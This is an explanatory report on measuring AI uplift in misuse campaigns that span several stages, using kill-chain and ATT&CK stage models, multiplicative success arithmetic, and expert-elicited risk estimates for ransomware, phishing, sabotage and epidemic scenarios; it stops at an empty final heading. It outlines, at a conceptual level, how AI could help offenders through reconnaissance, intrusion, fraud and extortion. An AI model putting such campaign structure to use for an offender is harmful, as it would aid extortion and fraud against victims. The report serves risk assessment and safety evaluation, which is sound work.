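# Evaluating AI misuse that spans several stages of one campaign

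## What compound misuse is and how uplift is defined

An extortionist might use an AI model to find companies with weak security and break into one. They might then use the same model to sort the stolen files, estimate what the victim could pay and write the ransom demand.

This is compound misuse, the use of AI at two or more stages of the same campaign. A campaign is a set of actions by one actor or group toward one harmful goal, in this case a ransom. A stage is a distinct step of the campaign, such as reconnaissance, intrusion, deception or extortion. Uplift is the difference AI makes to what an actor achieves, measured against a baseline. The baseline is what the same actor could do without the AI system, using the web, other software, accomplices and existing skill.

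AI developers also sort dangerous uses into harm domains, such as cyber, biological, fraud or influence operations, and compound misuse can stay inside one domain or cross several. Different sources divide the domains differently. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of its Claude models, covers seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its output). Developers' safety policies use shorter lists. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that nearly all of these policies set triggers for two domains: offensive cyber, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The same extortion could therefore count as purely cyber on one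 list and as cyber plus fraud on another.

### Three forms, and two things that look similar

In the simplest form of compound misuse, AI helps at many stages within one domain. For example, a Russian-speaking espionage group that Anthropic tracks used Claude from reconnaissance to organising the stolen data.

A campaign can also span several domains. Someone might break into a hotel-booking platform, which is a cyber offence, and then use the guest records to write believable payment requests, which is fraud. The fraud depends on the break-in, and a specialist in either domain would see only half of the scheme.

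In the remaining form, several AI systems hold separate roles in one campaign. For example, a lead agent may divide up the reconnaissance and assign the parts to subagents. An agent is an AI model that acts through software tools over many steps with limited human direction. The systems may also come from different companies, so that no provider has the whole campaign in its own records. This form can occur with either of the others.

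Unrelated offences by one person are not compound misuse. Someone who runs a romance scam in spring and writes malware against a different victim in autumn has run two campaigns, each with its own goal. It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether incidents belong to the same campaign. Investigators often connect them through shared tools and servers, which show that the same person or group was responsible but not that the incidents served the same goal. Better evidence is the use of something from one stage in another, such as stolen passwords that open the next system or a customer list that supplies the names for a fraud.

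A long task is not compound misuse if it covers only one stage of a campaign. An agent that spends ten hours looking for a flaw in one program is working on one stage. Four short requests would qualify if they were for choosing a victim, getting in, sorting files and drafting a threat. Repeating a single stage does not qualify either, because an actor who automates one step and runs it against thirty companies gains volume at that step and nothing at the others.

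### How analysts divide an operation into stages

All of this assumes an agreed way to divide an operation into stages. In computer security, the best-known scheme is the cyber kill chain. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, then at Lockheed Martin, adapted it from American military targeting doctrine in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns* (2011). It has seven phases: reconnaissance (researching and selecting a target), weaponization (packing malicious code into a deliverable file), delivery (sending the file), exploitation (triggering the code on the victim's machine), installation (setting up lasting access), command and control (opening a channel for remote control), and finally actions on objectives (carrying out the purpose of the intrusion).

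The phases are called a chain because an intruder has to get through every one, so a defender who blocks any of them stops the attack. Hutchins and colleagues add that an analyst who detects an intrusion in a late phase can assume the earlier phases succeeded, and should reconstruct them. The last phase, "actions on objectives", is broad for the study of compound misuse. It would cover reading the stolen data, setting the ransom and negotiating with the victim, which are quite different tasks, and AI might help with one and not another.

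MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour in real incidents, is finer-grained. MITRE, the American research corporation that maintains it, defines a tactic as the "why" of an action, the attacker's immediate goal. Techniques are the ways of reaching that goal. Most published studies use a version with 14 tactics: reconnaissance, developing resources, gaining initial access, running malicious code, keeping a foothold, gaining higher permissions, evading defences, stealing credentials, exploring the network, moving through it, collecting data, controlling compromised machines, taking data out, and damage or disruption. In April 2026, MITRE split evasion into two tactics, one for staying hidden and one for breaking the defenders' security tools, which raised the count to 15 (*Updates*, April 2026). The October edition of *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques under the 15 tactics.

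Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built the risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* on the ATT&CK matrix. They warn against reading the matrix from left to right as a longer kill chain, because attackers may take the tactics in another order, return to the same one several times, or skip some. They still preferred ATT&CK to the kill chain because its larger set of categories can describe both a beginner's attack in a few steps and a state's elaborate one. For their calculations, however, they had to treat an attack as a chain again. They kept only the tactics whose failure would make the whole attack fail, and assumed that the attacker must succeed at every one.

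Neither scheme was made for fraud, where getting in is often the easy part and the offender still has to turn access into money. Criminologists use crime scripts, which set out the steps of a crime from preparation to getting away. Derek Cornish borrowed the idea from cognitive science in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (1994). Leclerc and Morgenthaler (2023) reviewed 19 crime script studies in *Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet through crime scripts*. In the phishing script they describe at most length, offenders form a group and obtain fake websites, messages and forged documents. They arrange to steal bank cards or recruit money mules, people who lend their accounts to disguise where money goes. Next they contact victims, steal personal information, and get the card or a verification code, usually by posing as a bank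 employee on the phone. Then they withdraw or transfer the money and spend it.

Much of that script involves dealing with other people. Leclerc and Morgenthaler found that the different frauds all involved communicating with the victim, recruiting enablers and using money mules. Different offenders can carry out different steps, and a Dutch study in the review found that ransomware groups generally had around 15 members and often outsourced parts of the work. An AI model might plausibly take over much of the communication, but it is less obvious how it would supply a bank account in somebody else's name.

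MITRE has since tried to join the two traditions in its Fight Fraud Framework, which Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron introduced in April in *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3* (2026). The framework has seven tactics. Five come from ATT&CK with adjusted definitions. The other two are positioning, which covers preparing accounts or data once inside, and monetization, which covers turning stolen assets into usable funds. MITRE started the project because fraud analysts in banks see one part of an operation and cyber defenders see another, a problem directly relevant to compound misuse. But the first release deals with fraud as banks experience it, and includes only techniques whose effects the institution can see (Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues, *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework™ (MITRE F3™)*, 2026), so weeks of deception in private messages may leave little for a bank to see until the payment.

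*Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) proposed a common model of phases so that investigators of different online threats could share findings. Hutchins had co-written the original kill chain, and SecurityWeek described the problem he and Nimmo were addressing: there are many attackers, methods and targets, the teams that respond often work in silos, and there is "just one kill chain". Zhang raises a different objection, that the kill chain and ATT&CK both record what attackers have already done. That makes them useful for investigating past attacks but a weaker guide to what people might do with an unreleased model. If AI lets an offender drop a stage or merge two, the old list of stages will mislead anyone who relies on it.

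### Uplift is a comparison

Uplift is the difference Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is what an actor achieves with the AI system and Y(0) is what the same actor would have achieved in the same circumstances without it. In a real campaign that used AI, only Y(1) occurs. Investigators who find that an offender used AI at five stages have therefore established use, but they would need to know what the offender would have done without it to establish uplift. For example, an offender who asks a chatbot for a phishing email may already have had a usable template. The logs would then contain a harmful request, but the uplift at that step would be close to zero.

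If offenders improve after they take up AI, that doesn't show that AI caused the improvement either. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that in ordinary organisations, AI use and better performance can occur together because keener people adopted AI or because something else changed at the same time. The same problem applies to criminals, since the groups quickest to adopt new tools may be the ones that were improving anyway. Random assignment addresses this by letting chance decide who gets the AI, so that the outcomes of people without it can stand in for the missing Y(0).

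According to the same paper, leading organisations define uplift in contradictory ways. The research institute RAND uses the term for any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute uses it for the help bad actors might get with harmful tasks. OpenAI seldom uses the term, and has used it for the change in performance from one model version to the next, which involves no human comparison. Anthropic now defines it as how much more harm was caused with AI than without it. This definition is counterfactual, so an investigator who has only the records of the AI-assisted operation must judge how much harm would have occurred without AI.

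Measured uplift depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Murray and colleagues use a world in which attackers have no AI, or only AI too weak to solve the easiest task in their tests. A developer deciding whether to release a model usually asks a narrower question, which Zhang discusses as marginal risk: how much does this model add to what is already available, including older models and those that anyone can download? Zhang notes that shared baselines are often hard to establish for these comparisons. If five successive models each add a little to the last, every release will show a small marginal risk while the total uplift over a world without AI keeps growing. Both figures would be correct, so an assessor should state which one they are reporting.

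The baseline also depends on the actor. A ransomware group that already hires programmers can use a model to write malware in their place, but a lone beginner may have had nobody to write it before. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes more generally that what counts as uplift should follow from an explicit risk model that states who the actor is and what that actor wants. A modest gain in competence might be enough for someone who wants to cause a public disturbance but far too little for someone with larger aims.

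Even with the actor and baseline fixed, uplift can take several forms. Murray and colleagues distinguish between a higher chance that an attack succeeds ("efficacy uplift"), a larger number of attacks ("volume uplift"), and the ability to attack bigger, richer or better-defended victims ("target uplift"). Their models also have a separate term for the damage each successful attack does, since AI could increase that damage without changing the success rate, for instance by finding the most compromising files in a stolen archive.

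Lower cost is harder to classify. Offenders may keep the savings or spend them on more attempts. Lower cost may also bring in people who would otherwise never have tried, and Murray and colleagues count the number of actors as a separate factor. The baseline for these newcomers is no campaign, so a study of how much AI improves the performance of existing offenders would not measure this effect.

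These distinctions matter because a test can easily detect one kind of help and miss another. If people with AI complete a task no more often than people without it, but in half the time, researchers who score only completion will find no uplift, even though an offender with the same tools could make twice as many attempts in the same time. This is one reason to favour the advice in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* to measure at several points in a procedure and record how people used the AI.

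### Testing one domain at a time

Most tests of dangerous capability are single-domain evaluations, which measure a model's ability to help with harm in one domain, for example through virology questions or hacking exercises. Developers' safety policies did much to establish this pattern. As Zhang recounts, the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 made such policies standard among the large companies, and they take an if-then form in which a company applies certain safeguards if a model's abilities cross a threshold in a given domain. These commitments require a test in each domain. Specialized expertise is probably another reason, since only virologists can write a hard virology test, and they have no special insight into bank fraud. Uplift studies follow the same pattern. One developer's policy, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, describes them as comparing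 people with and without a model on "a specific type of attack".

The arrangement is reasonable for finding out whether a model is dangerous in virology or in hacking. Murray and colleagues object that measuring capabilities in isolation leaves out the interactions between them, and in a campaign those interactions may decide the outcome. Someone assessing the extortionist's scheme might have one score for hacking and another for persuasive writing, from tests with different assumed offenders, baselines and units of success. Adding the scores to judge the campaign could overstate the danger if the model helped with stages the offender could already manage, or understate it if several modest gains together enabled the offender to complete an operation that would otherwise have failed halfway.

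## How help at several stages combines: the arithmetic

Suppose the extortionist's campaign has five stages and fails if any one of them fails. The chance that it succeeds is then a product:

P(campaign) = P(S1) × P(S2 | S1) × P(S3 | S1 and S2) × …

S1 is success at stage 1, and P(S2 | S1) is the chance of success at stage 2 for an actor who has got through stage 1. The chance of getting through both stages is P(S1) × P(S2 | S1). If 100 offenders try to break in, 50 succeed and half of those find files worth a ransom, then 25 have got through both stages. Murray and colleagues build their cyber risk models on this product.

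Suppose a campaign has five stages, and the chance of success at each is 0.5 without AI and 0.6 with it. AI then multiplies the chance at each stage by only 1.2, but the whole campaign's chance rises from 0.5⁵ to 0.6⁵, or from 3.1% to 7.8%, a factor of about 2.5. A developer that tests each stage separately and raises an alarm at a factor of 1.5 would measure 1.2 five times and raise no alarm, even though three stages combined already exceed that threshold (1.2³ ≈ 1.73).

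Adding up the gains from each stage understates the combined effect. Help at one stage raises the campaign's success rate from 3.1% to 3.75%, a gain of about 0.6 percentage points. Five such gains add up to 3.1 points, but help at all five stages raises the rate by 4.7 points. The sum misses a third of the gain because help at one stage brings more offenders to the next, where help then has a larger effect. Risk scores that add points for each stage have the same flaw.

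*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) describes the same pattern in production. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned. In the model, a product passes through n tasks and its expected value is proportional to q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ, where each q is the average share of the product's value that the worker on that task preserves. A q of 0.95 can mean a 5% chance of losing all the value or a certain loss of 5% of it. Partial losses matter in misuse campaigns too, since careless sorting of stolen files might reduce a ransom without ending the extortion.

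Under this model, small differences in skill produce large differences in output, and a better worker at one task adds more when the workers at the other tasks are good. Kremer also assumes that quantity cannot replace quality within one chain, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one. AI weakens that assumption somewhat, because an offender who can recognise a good ransom letter can generate fifty and use the best. This only works at stages where the offender can judge the result before using it.

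### Stages with more than one way through

Actors can often get through a stage by different routes. If A and B are independent and the actor can try both,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B).

The subtraction removes the cases in which both methods would work, which the sum counts twice. AI can therefore raise a stage's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6 without improving the offender's usual method, just by supplying another that works 20% of the time (0.5 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.6).

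Help with one route also matters less when the offender has alternatives. An offender with two independent ways in, each with a 0.5 chance of success, has a 0.75 chance of getting in. Raising one route's chance to 0.6 raises the overall chance to 0.8, a factor of 1.07, compared with 1.2 if that were the only route.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) treats separately the case in which an actor can try only one route, for instance because trying a second would risk exposure. In that case, an extra method with a 20% chance of success adds nothing for someone who already has one with a 50% chance. The paper also counts stages shared by several routes only once. If there are two ways in and four shared stages, each with a 0.5 chance of success, the campaign's chance is 0.75 × 0.5⁴, or 4.7%. Treating the routes as two separate campaigns of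 3.1% each and combining them would give 6.2%, because the actor would get two tries at the shared stages.

### One hard stage

If one of the five stages is a bottleneck with a 0.01 chance of success and the others stay at 0.5, the campaign succeeds 0.0625% of the time, or once in 1,600 attempts. Help that raises the other four stages to 0.6 roughly doubles the success rate, to once in about 770. Help that raises only the bottleneck, from 0.01 to 0.1, multiplies the rate by ten, to once in 160. If the bottleneck stays at 0.01, perfect help with the other four stages raises the success rate only to 1%.

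An assessor therefore learns little from knowing that AI helped at four stages out of five unless they also know how hard the fifth was. The effect of that help can also change if another tool makes the fifth stage easier. Once the chance of success at this bottleneck has risen to 0.1, the same help with the four easier stages adds 0.67 percentage points to the campaign's chance of success, up from 0.07. Murray and colleagues want risk models to capture this kind of interaction.

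Help with the easy stages might also improve the odds at the bottleneck by freeing time for it. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model a worker with fixed hours who moves the time saved by automation to the remaining tasks. If an offender did this and the extra hours doubled the chance of success at the bottleneck to 0.02, help with the four easy stages would multiply the campaign's chance of success by 4.1 instead of 2.1. That is plausible where the hard part is winning a victim's trust, which takes patience, but much less so where the offender lacks a material or a contact that no amount of time will supply. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that averages over tasks mislead when task qualities multiply, and that forecasters should look at the structure of the bottlenecks instead.

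### Hours of work

AI can also make a campaign cheaper without making it likelier to succeed. Take a campaign of 100 hours, 40 of which AI cannot shorten, perhaps because the offender spends them meeting accomplices. If AI doubles the speed of the other 60 hours of work, the campaign takes 70 hours, a speed-up of 1.4. At ten times the speed it takes 46 hours, a speed-up of 2.2. If the 60 hours vanished altogether, 40 would remain, so no speed-up elsewhere can exceed a factor of 2.5. In general,

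speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s),

where f is the share of the work that AI cannot shorten and s is the speed-up of the rest.

This is Amdahl's law, although Amdahl (1967) contained no equations. Amdahl, an IBM engineer, argued that computers with many parallel processors would disappoint. About 40% of the instructions computers executed were for "housekeeping", or managing data, which seemed to require sequential processing. He thought a specialised machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its size, so he put the limit at five to seven times the sequential rate. Similarly, halving the 40 fixed hours in the 100-hour campaign would raise the maximum speedup from 2.5 to 5 times.

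The ceiling applies only to a campaign of fixed size. Justin Rattner of Intel pointed out, in a note to a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, that the sequential part becomes negligible when the problem grows. An offender who uses AI to read ten times as many stolen files, rather than the same files faster, isn't bound by the 2.5 limit. An offender whose 40 hours are mostly waiting isn't bound by it either, since they can run other campaigns in the meantime.

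Moving work between stages also takes time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm in which a person must check AI's output unless it goes straight into another AI step, so a run of AI steps needs only one check, at the end. Suppose the 60 hours consist of three 20-hour stages that AI completes almost instantly, and that each check takes five hours. If the three stages are adjacent, the offender checks once and the campaign takes 45 hours. If they are separated by stages that only a person can do, the offender checks three times and the campaign takes 55 hours. AI gives the same help in both cases, but the speed-up is 2.2 when the stages are adjacent and 1.8 when they are separated.

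A single final check is worthwhile only if the AI is fairly reliable, because an error at any stage spoils the whole run. Suppose that AI runs cost nothing and that the offender repeats whatever fails a check. With three stages and a 50% success rate at each, the offender would need eight final checks on average, or six checks if they checked every stage separately. At 90%, they would need 1.4 final checks or 3.3 separate ones. The two methods need the same number of checks at about 58%. Demirer and colleagues find such thresholds in their model, where better AI may change little until longer runs become worthwhile and the firm reorganises several steps at once. In their data on ordinary occupations and business processes, steps done by AI were adjacent far more often than expected by chance.

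### Correlated stages and unequal skill

Multiplying the probability of success at each stage, given success at all the earlier ones, gives the exact probability that the whole campaign succeeds, no matter how closely the stages depend on one another. But a separate test of each stage usually measures instead how often people succeed at that stage from a fresh start, whether or not they would have reached it.

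A political forecast shows how much this can matter. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes how the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the 2016 Republican nomination, by naming six stages and giving him at most a 50% chance of passing each. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put his chance at 75%. Trump's success at the early stages was evidence that he would do well at the later ones. Similarly, someone who has broken into a well-defended company is probably better than average at the later stages of an attack.

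In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park (2026) give a formula for testing how much such links change the five-stage result. It comes from a method that engineers use to estimate human error in nuclear plants. The chance of failing a task after failing the previous one is a + (1 − a)k, where k is the chance of failure if the tasks are independent and a is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. Here we apply the formula to success instead of failure. If the independent chance of passing each stage is 0.5 and a is 0.5, an offender who has just passed one stage has a 0.75 chance of passing the next. The table applies this to all five stages, using the method's five standard levels of dependence.

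| Degree of dependence (a) | Campaign without AI | Campaign with AI | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 3.1% | 7.8% | 2.5 |
| 0.05 (low) | 3.8% | 8.9% | 2.3 |
| 0.14 (moderate) | 5.3% | 11.2% | 2.1 |
| 0.5 (high) | 15.8% | 24.6% | 1.6 |
| 1 (complete) | 50% | 60% | 1.2 |

In every row, a separate test of each stage would show the same rise from 0.5 to 0.6. It's hard to say which row fits a real campaign. Yang and Park note that the standard levels never had a documented basis. Their own estimates, from student operators on a reactor simulator, ranged from about 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions, and each was based on only one or two joint failures.

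Differences in skill can almost eliminate the combined effect of help at several stages. Suppose half of all offenders are experts, who have a 0.9 chance of succeeding at each stage, and half are beginners, who have a 0.1 chance. If AI raises the beginners' chance to 0.3 and does nothing for the experts, the average at each stage rises from 0.5 to 0.6, as in the previous example. Yet the share of five-stage campaigns that succeed rises only from 29.5% to 29.6%, because experts account for nearly all the successes. The beginners' chance of completing a campaign rises 243-fold, but only to 0.24%. Murray and colleagues deal with shared causes like skill by fixing the type of actor in each scenario, or by making skill a separate variable that influences several stages.

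Errors that carry over from one stage to the next also reduce the factor. A model might write a plausible but wrong summary of a victim's finances, and the mistake might surface only when the ransom demand fails. Suppose each of the four hand-offs has a 10% risk of a hidden, fatal mistake that an offender working without AI would have caught. The AI-assisted campaign then succeeds 5.1% of the time instead of 7.8%, and the factor falls from 2.5 to 1.6. Kremer considers sequential production, where workers can catch a mistake before anyone wastes more effort on a defective item. The most skilled workers then belong at the late stages, where an error destroys the most accumulated work. For the same reason, an extortionist might leave the early stages to AI and negotiate in person.

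The result also depends on how many stages an assessor divides the campaign into. Ten stages, each with a 0.5 chance of success, would give an overall success rate of 0.1%, and a gain of 1.2 at each stage would multiply that rate by 6.2. But if the ten stages are the original five cut in half, each half should have a chance of about 0.71 and a gain of about 1.1, which brings the factor back to 2.5. According to Arbital, people asked for many separate probabilities tend to give middling ones, so a finer division can produce a lower baseline and a larger uplift even when the campaign is the same.

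### Attempts and harm

To get from the chance of success to expected harm, Murray and colleagues multiply four factors:

expected harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success.

If 100 offenders each make two attempts a year, succeed 3.1% of the time and take $100,000 per success, the expected harm is $625,000 a year. With AI help at all five stages, it is about $1.56 million. If AI also allows three attempts instead of two and raises the average ransom by a fifth, the harm reaches $2.8 million, 4.5 times the baseline.

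New actors need a separate calculation. Fifty newcomers with the same 7.8% chance would add another $1.4 million, but fifty of the AI-assisted beginners described above, each with a 0.24% chance, would add about $44,000. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more people may try as success becomes more likely, but they left this effect out of their calculations.

People also tend to attempt what looks feasible, so success rates among observed campaigns can mislead. If 20 of 100 attempts a year succeed, and AI draws in 200 more that succeed 5% of the time, the success rate falls from 20% to 10% while the number of successes rises from 20 to 30. Abandoned plans can also lead to double counting. In some of their models, Murray and colleagues treat a complete failure of reconnaissance as an attempt that never happened and set that stage's chance of success at 100%. An assessor who does this and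 also credits AI with a higher chance of success at reconnaissance counts the same help twice.

### When compounding is large

Help at any stage can multiply the chance of success there by at most 1 divided by the baseline chance. Across five stages at 0.5, help can multiply the overall chance by up to 32, but five stages at 0.9 already give a 59% chance of success, so even perfect help multiplies it by only 1.7. Compounding is therefore largest for actors of middling ability who face many necessary stages that fail for separate reasons, and who get substantial help at most of them. It is negligible for experts, and it adds little to the absolute chance of success if the campaign depends on a nearly impossible stage that AI doesn't make easier.

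The relative increase from help also shrinks when an actor needs only one success and can keep trying. In the original five-stage example, help raises the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts from 47% to 80%, a factor of 1.7. Over 100 attempts, it raises the chance from 96% to almost 100%.

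## Risk models built from expert estimates

The calculations so far used invented probabilities. Real ones are hard to find, because public records seldom show how often attackers succeed at each stage. SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, has therefore asked security experts for estimates.

### A pilot on one stage

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, began with a single stage of an attack on a large American company, in which a crime group creates and deploys malware. They gave experts a baseline 25% chance that the group would succeed without AI. They then showed the experts five puzzles from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking challenges, in order of difficulty. The fastest human team had needed 7 minutes for the easiest and five and a half hours for the hardest. For each puzzle,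 the experts estimated the group's chance of success if it had a model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder.

The estimates were 30–35% with the models of early 2025 and rose to 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. The lower range is 1.2 to 1.4 times the baseline, close to the gain per stage in the five-stage example above.

These numbers come from very few people. Of the 20 experts invited, seven answered every question, and the researchers dropped two of those for misreading what was asked. The experts had split into two discussion groups, which reached opposite views. On the second-hardest puzzle, three people in one group gave final estimates of 55–60%, while two in the other both said 33%. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from such a model. The second replied that a puzzle is one isolated problem, whereas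 real malware work is messy and involves many connected ones. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more puzzles would not settle this disagreement.

### From one stage to nine kinds of attack

In December 2025, SaferAI and its co-authors extended the method to whole attacks in two papers. Much of the arithmetic in the previous section comes from those papers. The work has six steps.

Murray and colleagues first chose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. Their example lists gave 560 combinations, which they cut to nine by favouring attacks that were realistic, common in the past and likely to benefit from AI. In the simplest, an amateur uses phishing to get into a company's email and changes the bank details on an invoice. Other criminals steal data with purchased passwords, sell access to hacked companies, flood websites with traffic, or hold small or large firms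 to ransom. State hackers sabotage a small or a large electricity supplier, or steal weapons designs. Murray and colleagues paired scenarios with small and large victims to test whether AI lets attackers move up to bigger targets.

The second step was to split each attack into the ATT&CK tactics it required, and to add the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year and the damage per success. The third was to set a baseline for every factor from incident data, case histories and security companies' surveys. One expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether this review would catch errors, the researchers gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, having falsified three of them and the reasons given for those three. The reviewer objected to all three.

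Fourth, they tied each factor to a benchmark that could serve as a proxy for AI's ability to affect it. They used Cybench again, along with BountyBench, which tests whether a model can find, exploit or repair real software flaws whose discoverers had received a reward.

The fifth step was to estimate how each factor would change with better AI, using a Delphi study. This is a survey in rounds in which experts answer alone, discuss their reasons and then answer again. Nine of the 43 security experts approached took part. In each round, every expert made 50 best guesses, one for each of ten factors at five levels of AI ability, and gave a plausible range and a statement of confidence for each guess. Because a Delphi study takes weeks or months, the human experts covered only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. For the other eight, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five invented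 experts, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

Finally, Murray and colleagues put the estimates into a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which uncertain quantities depend on which others. The benchmark scores are at the top, so changing a score changes every factor below it. They calculated the total by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each factor from its estimated range and multiplies the values together. This gives a spread of possible totals. Each draw takes all its values from the same expert, which preserves any tendency for someone who is pessimistic about one factor to be pessimistic about the rest.

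### The ransomware scenario

The attackers in this scenario are groups of about ten people who rent ransomware from a larger criminal operation. They break into firms with revenue of $10 million to $50 million, copy the files, encrypt the originals and demand payment. Without AI, the baseline is

10 groups × 200 attempts a year × 6.4% success × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

The baseline of 10 groups comes from a chain of assumptions. Murray and colleagues start with about 700 criminal affiliates and assume that 200 of them are groups of the right size. They then assume that 40% of those groups attack firms this small, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a flaw in a public-facing system. The second 40% comes from one of several conflicting sources. Other sources report data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, and using one of those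 figures would have more than doubled the baseline. Murray and colleagues give a range of 1 to 40 for the number of groups.

Recovery accounts for most of the harm from a successful attack, at $650,000. About 30% of victims also pay a ransom, at an average of $550,000, which adds $165,000 per successful attack. If AI helped an extortionist raise ransoms by half, total harm per attack would therefore rise by only about 10%.

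The table gives the most likely value for nine of the ten factors that AI might change. It omits the size of the ransom because the baseline of $165,000 is an average that includes victims who pay nothing, while the AI estimates appear to cover only those who pay. The values in the AI columns come from the simulated experts, and "2025 AI" means the best public benchmark results the authors had in October 2025.

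| Factor | No AI | 2025 AI | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining higher permissions | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Moving through the network | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting the data | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Victim pays | 30% | 34% | 30% |
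| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

No stage improves by more than a factor of 1.3. But if we multiply the most likely values and keep the other stages at their baselines, the chance of a technically successful attack rises from 6.4% to about 10% with 2025 AI, and to 13% with AI that solves both benchmarks.

This calculation is only a rough guide. Murray and colleagues warn that multiplying most likely values is statistically unsound, because the average of a lopsided distribution is well away from its most likely value. In their simulation with 2025 AI, the middle 90% of results for the chance of success ran from 0.4% to 15%, which includes the 6.4% baseline. For total harm, the middle 90% ran from $8.8 million to $1.7 billion a year, about a 200-fold difference.

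The human experts' discussion was more informative about bottlenecks. Some argued that the hardest part of joining a ransomware operation is being accepted. LockBit, once the largest such operation, had asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought groups might avoid making many more attempts because they would attract attention. The experts disagreed strongly about whether victims would pay more often. A model that codes well may be no better at negotiating, and many companies have a policy on whether to pay. AI could therefore improve most of the technical stages, but groups could still be limited by trust, caution and victims' choices.

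### Results across the nine scenarios

With 2025 AI, expected harm rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for the amateur phisher. The simulated experts attributed this to AI's help with researching victims and writing personalized emails. AI that solved both benchmarks raised expected harm further. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more from AI.

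The two exceptions, where estimated harm fell, were state espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts expected the AI of the time to mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the average even where they expected little change. The apparent fall in harm is therefore weak evidence that AI hinders spies.

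Efficacy uplift, a higher chance of success per attempt, appeared in every scenario except espionage and data theft with purchased passwords. Volume uplift, an increase in the number of attacks, was among the largest in the data-theft scenario. In the scenario of ransomware against large firms, attempts succeeded more often but expected harm fell, partly because the estimated ransom was lower.

The number of attempts per attacker was never the main reason for a change in harm. The simulated experts predicted that the risk of arrest and a shortage of infrastructure would limit attackers. Case reports could contradict this judgement about how criminals behave.

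Evidence for target uplift, the ability to attack bigger victims, was mixed. The number of ransomware groups attacking small firms rose, but the number attacking large firms barely increased. For electricity suppliers, the number of attackers grew faster for the large target, while successful attacks grew faster for the small one.

To find out which stages mattered most, Murray and colleagues used logarithms to divide the credit for each change among the stages. If AI doubles the chance of success at one stage and quadruples it at another, the second gets two-thirds of the credit, because quadrupling is doubling twice. The five tactics that mattered most were getting in, running malicious code, gaining higher permissions, moving through the network, and causing damage or disruption. Getting in was among the most important tactics in many scenarios, but its estimated chance of success fell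 in some.

### Forecasts of biological risk

For biology, the closest comparison is a forecast of the final outcome. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalist forecasters, for the annual risk that people would cause an epidemic that kills 100,000. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that AI had several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. This raises expected deaths from at least 300 a year to at least 1,500.

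This fivefold rise can't be split into stages, so it doesn't show whether the experts thought AI would help most with planning, laboratory work or something else, or whether they expected more people to try. But Murray and colleagues recognise that asking about the whole outcome lets experts draw on knowledge that a list of stages would leave out, and avoids multiplying estimates that rest on different assumptions about the attack.

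A follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared forecasts of a randomised trial with its result. The trial tested whether AI helps people with laboratory tasks. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, predicted the result more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the result, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of an outbreak would only double.

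In a simple product of stages, a fivefold gain at one stage would multiply the total by five. The forecasters did not treat uplift on a laboratory task as uplift for the whole campaign. They may have thought that much of the risk comes from people who already have the skills, or that success in a trial would only partly carry over to an attack.

### How far to trust the numbers

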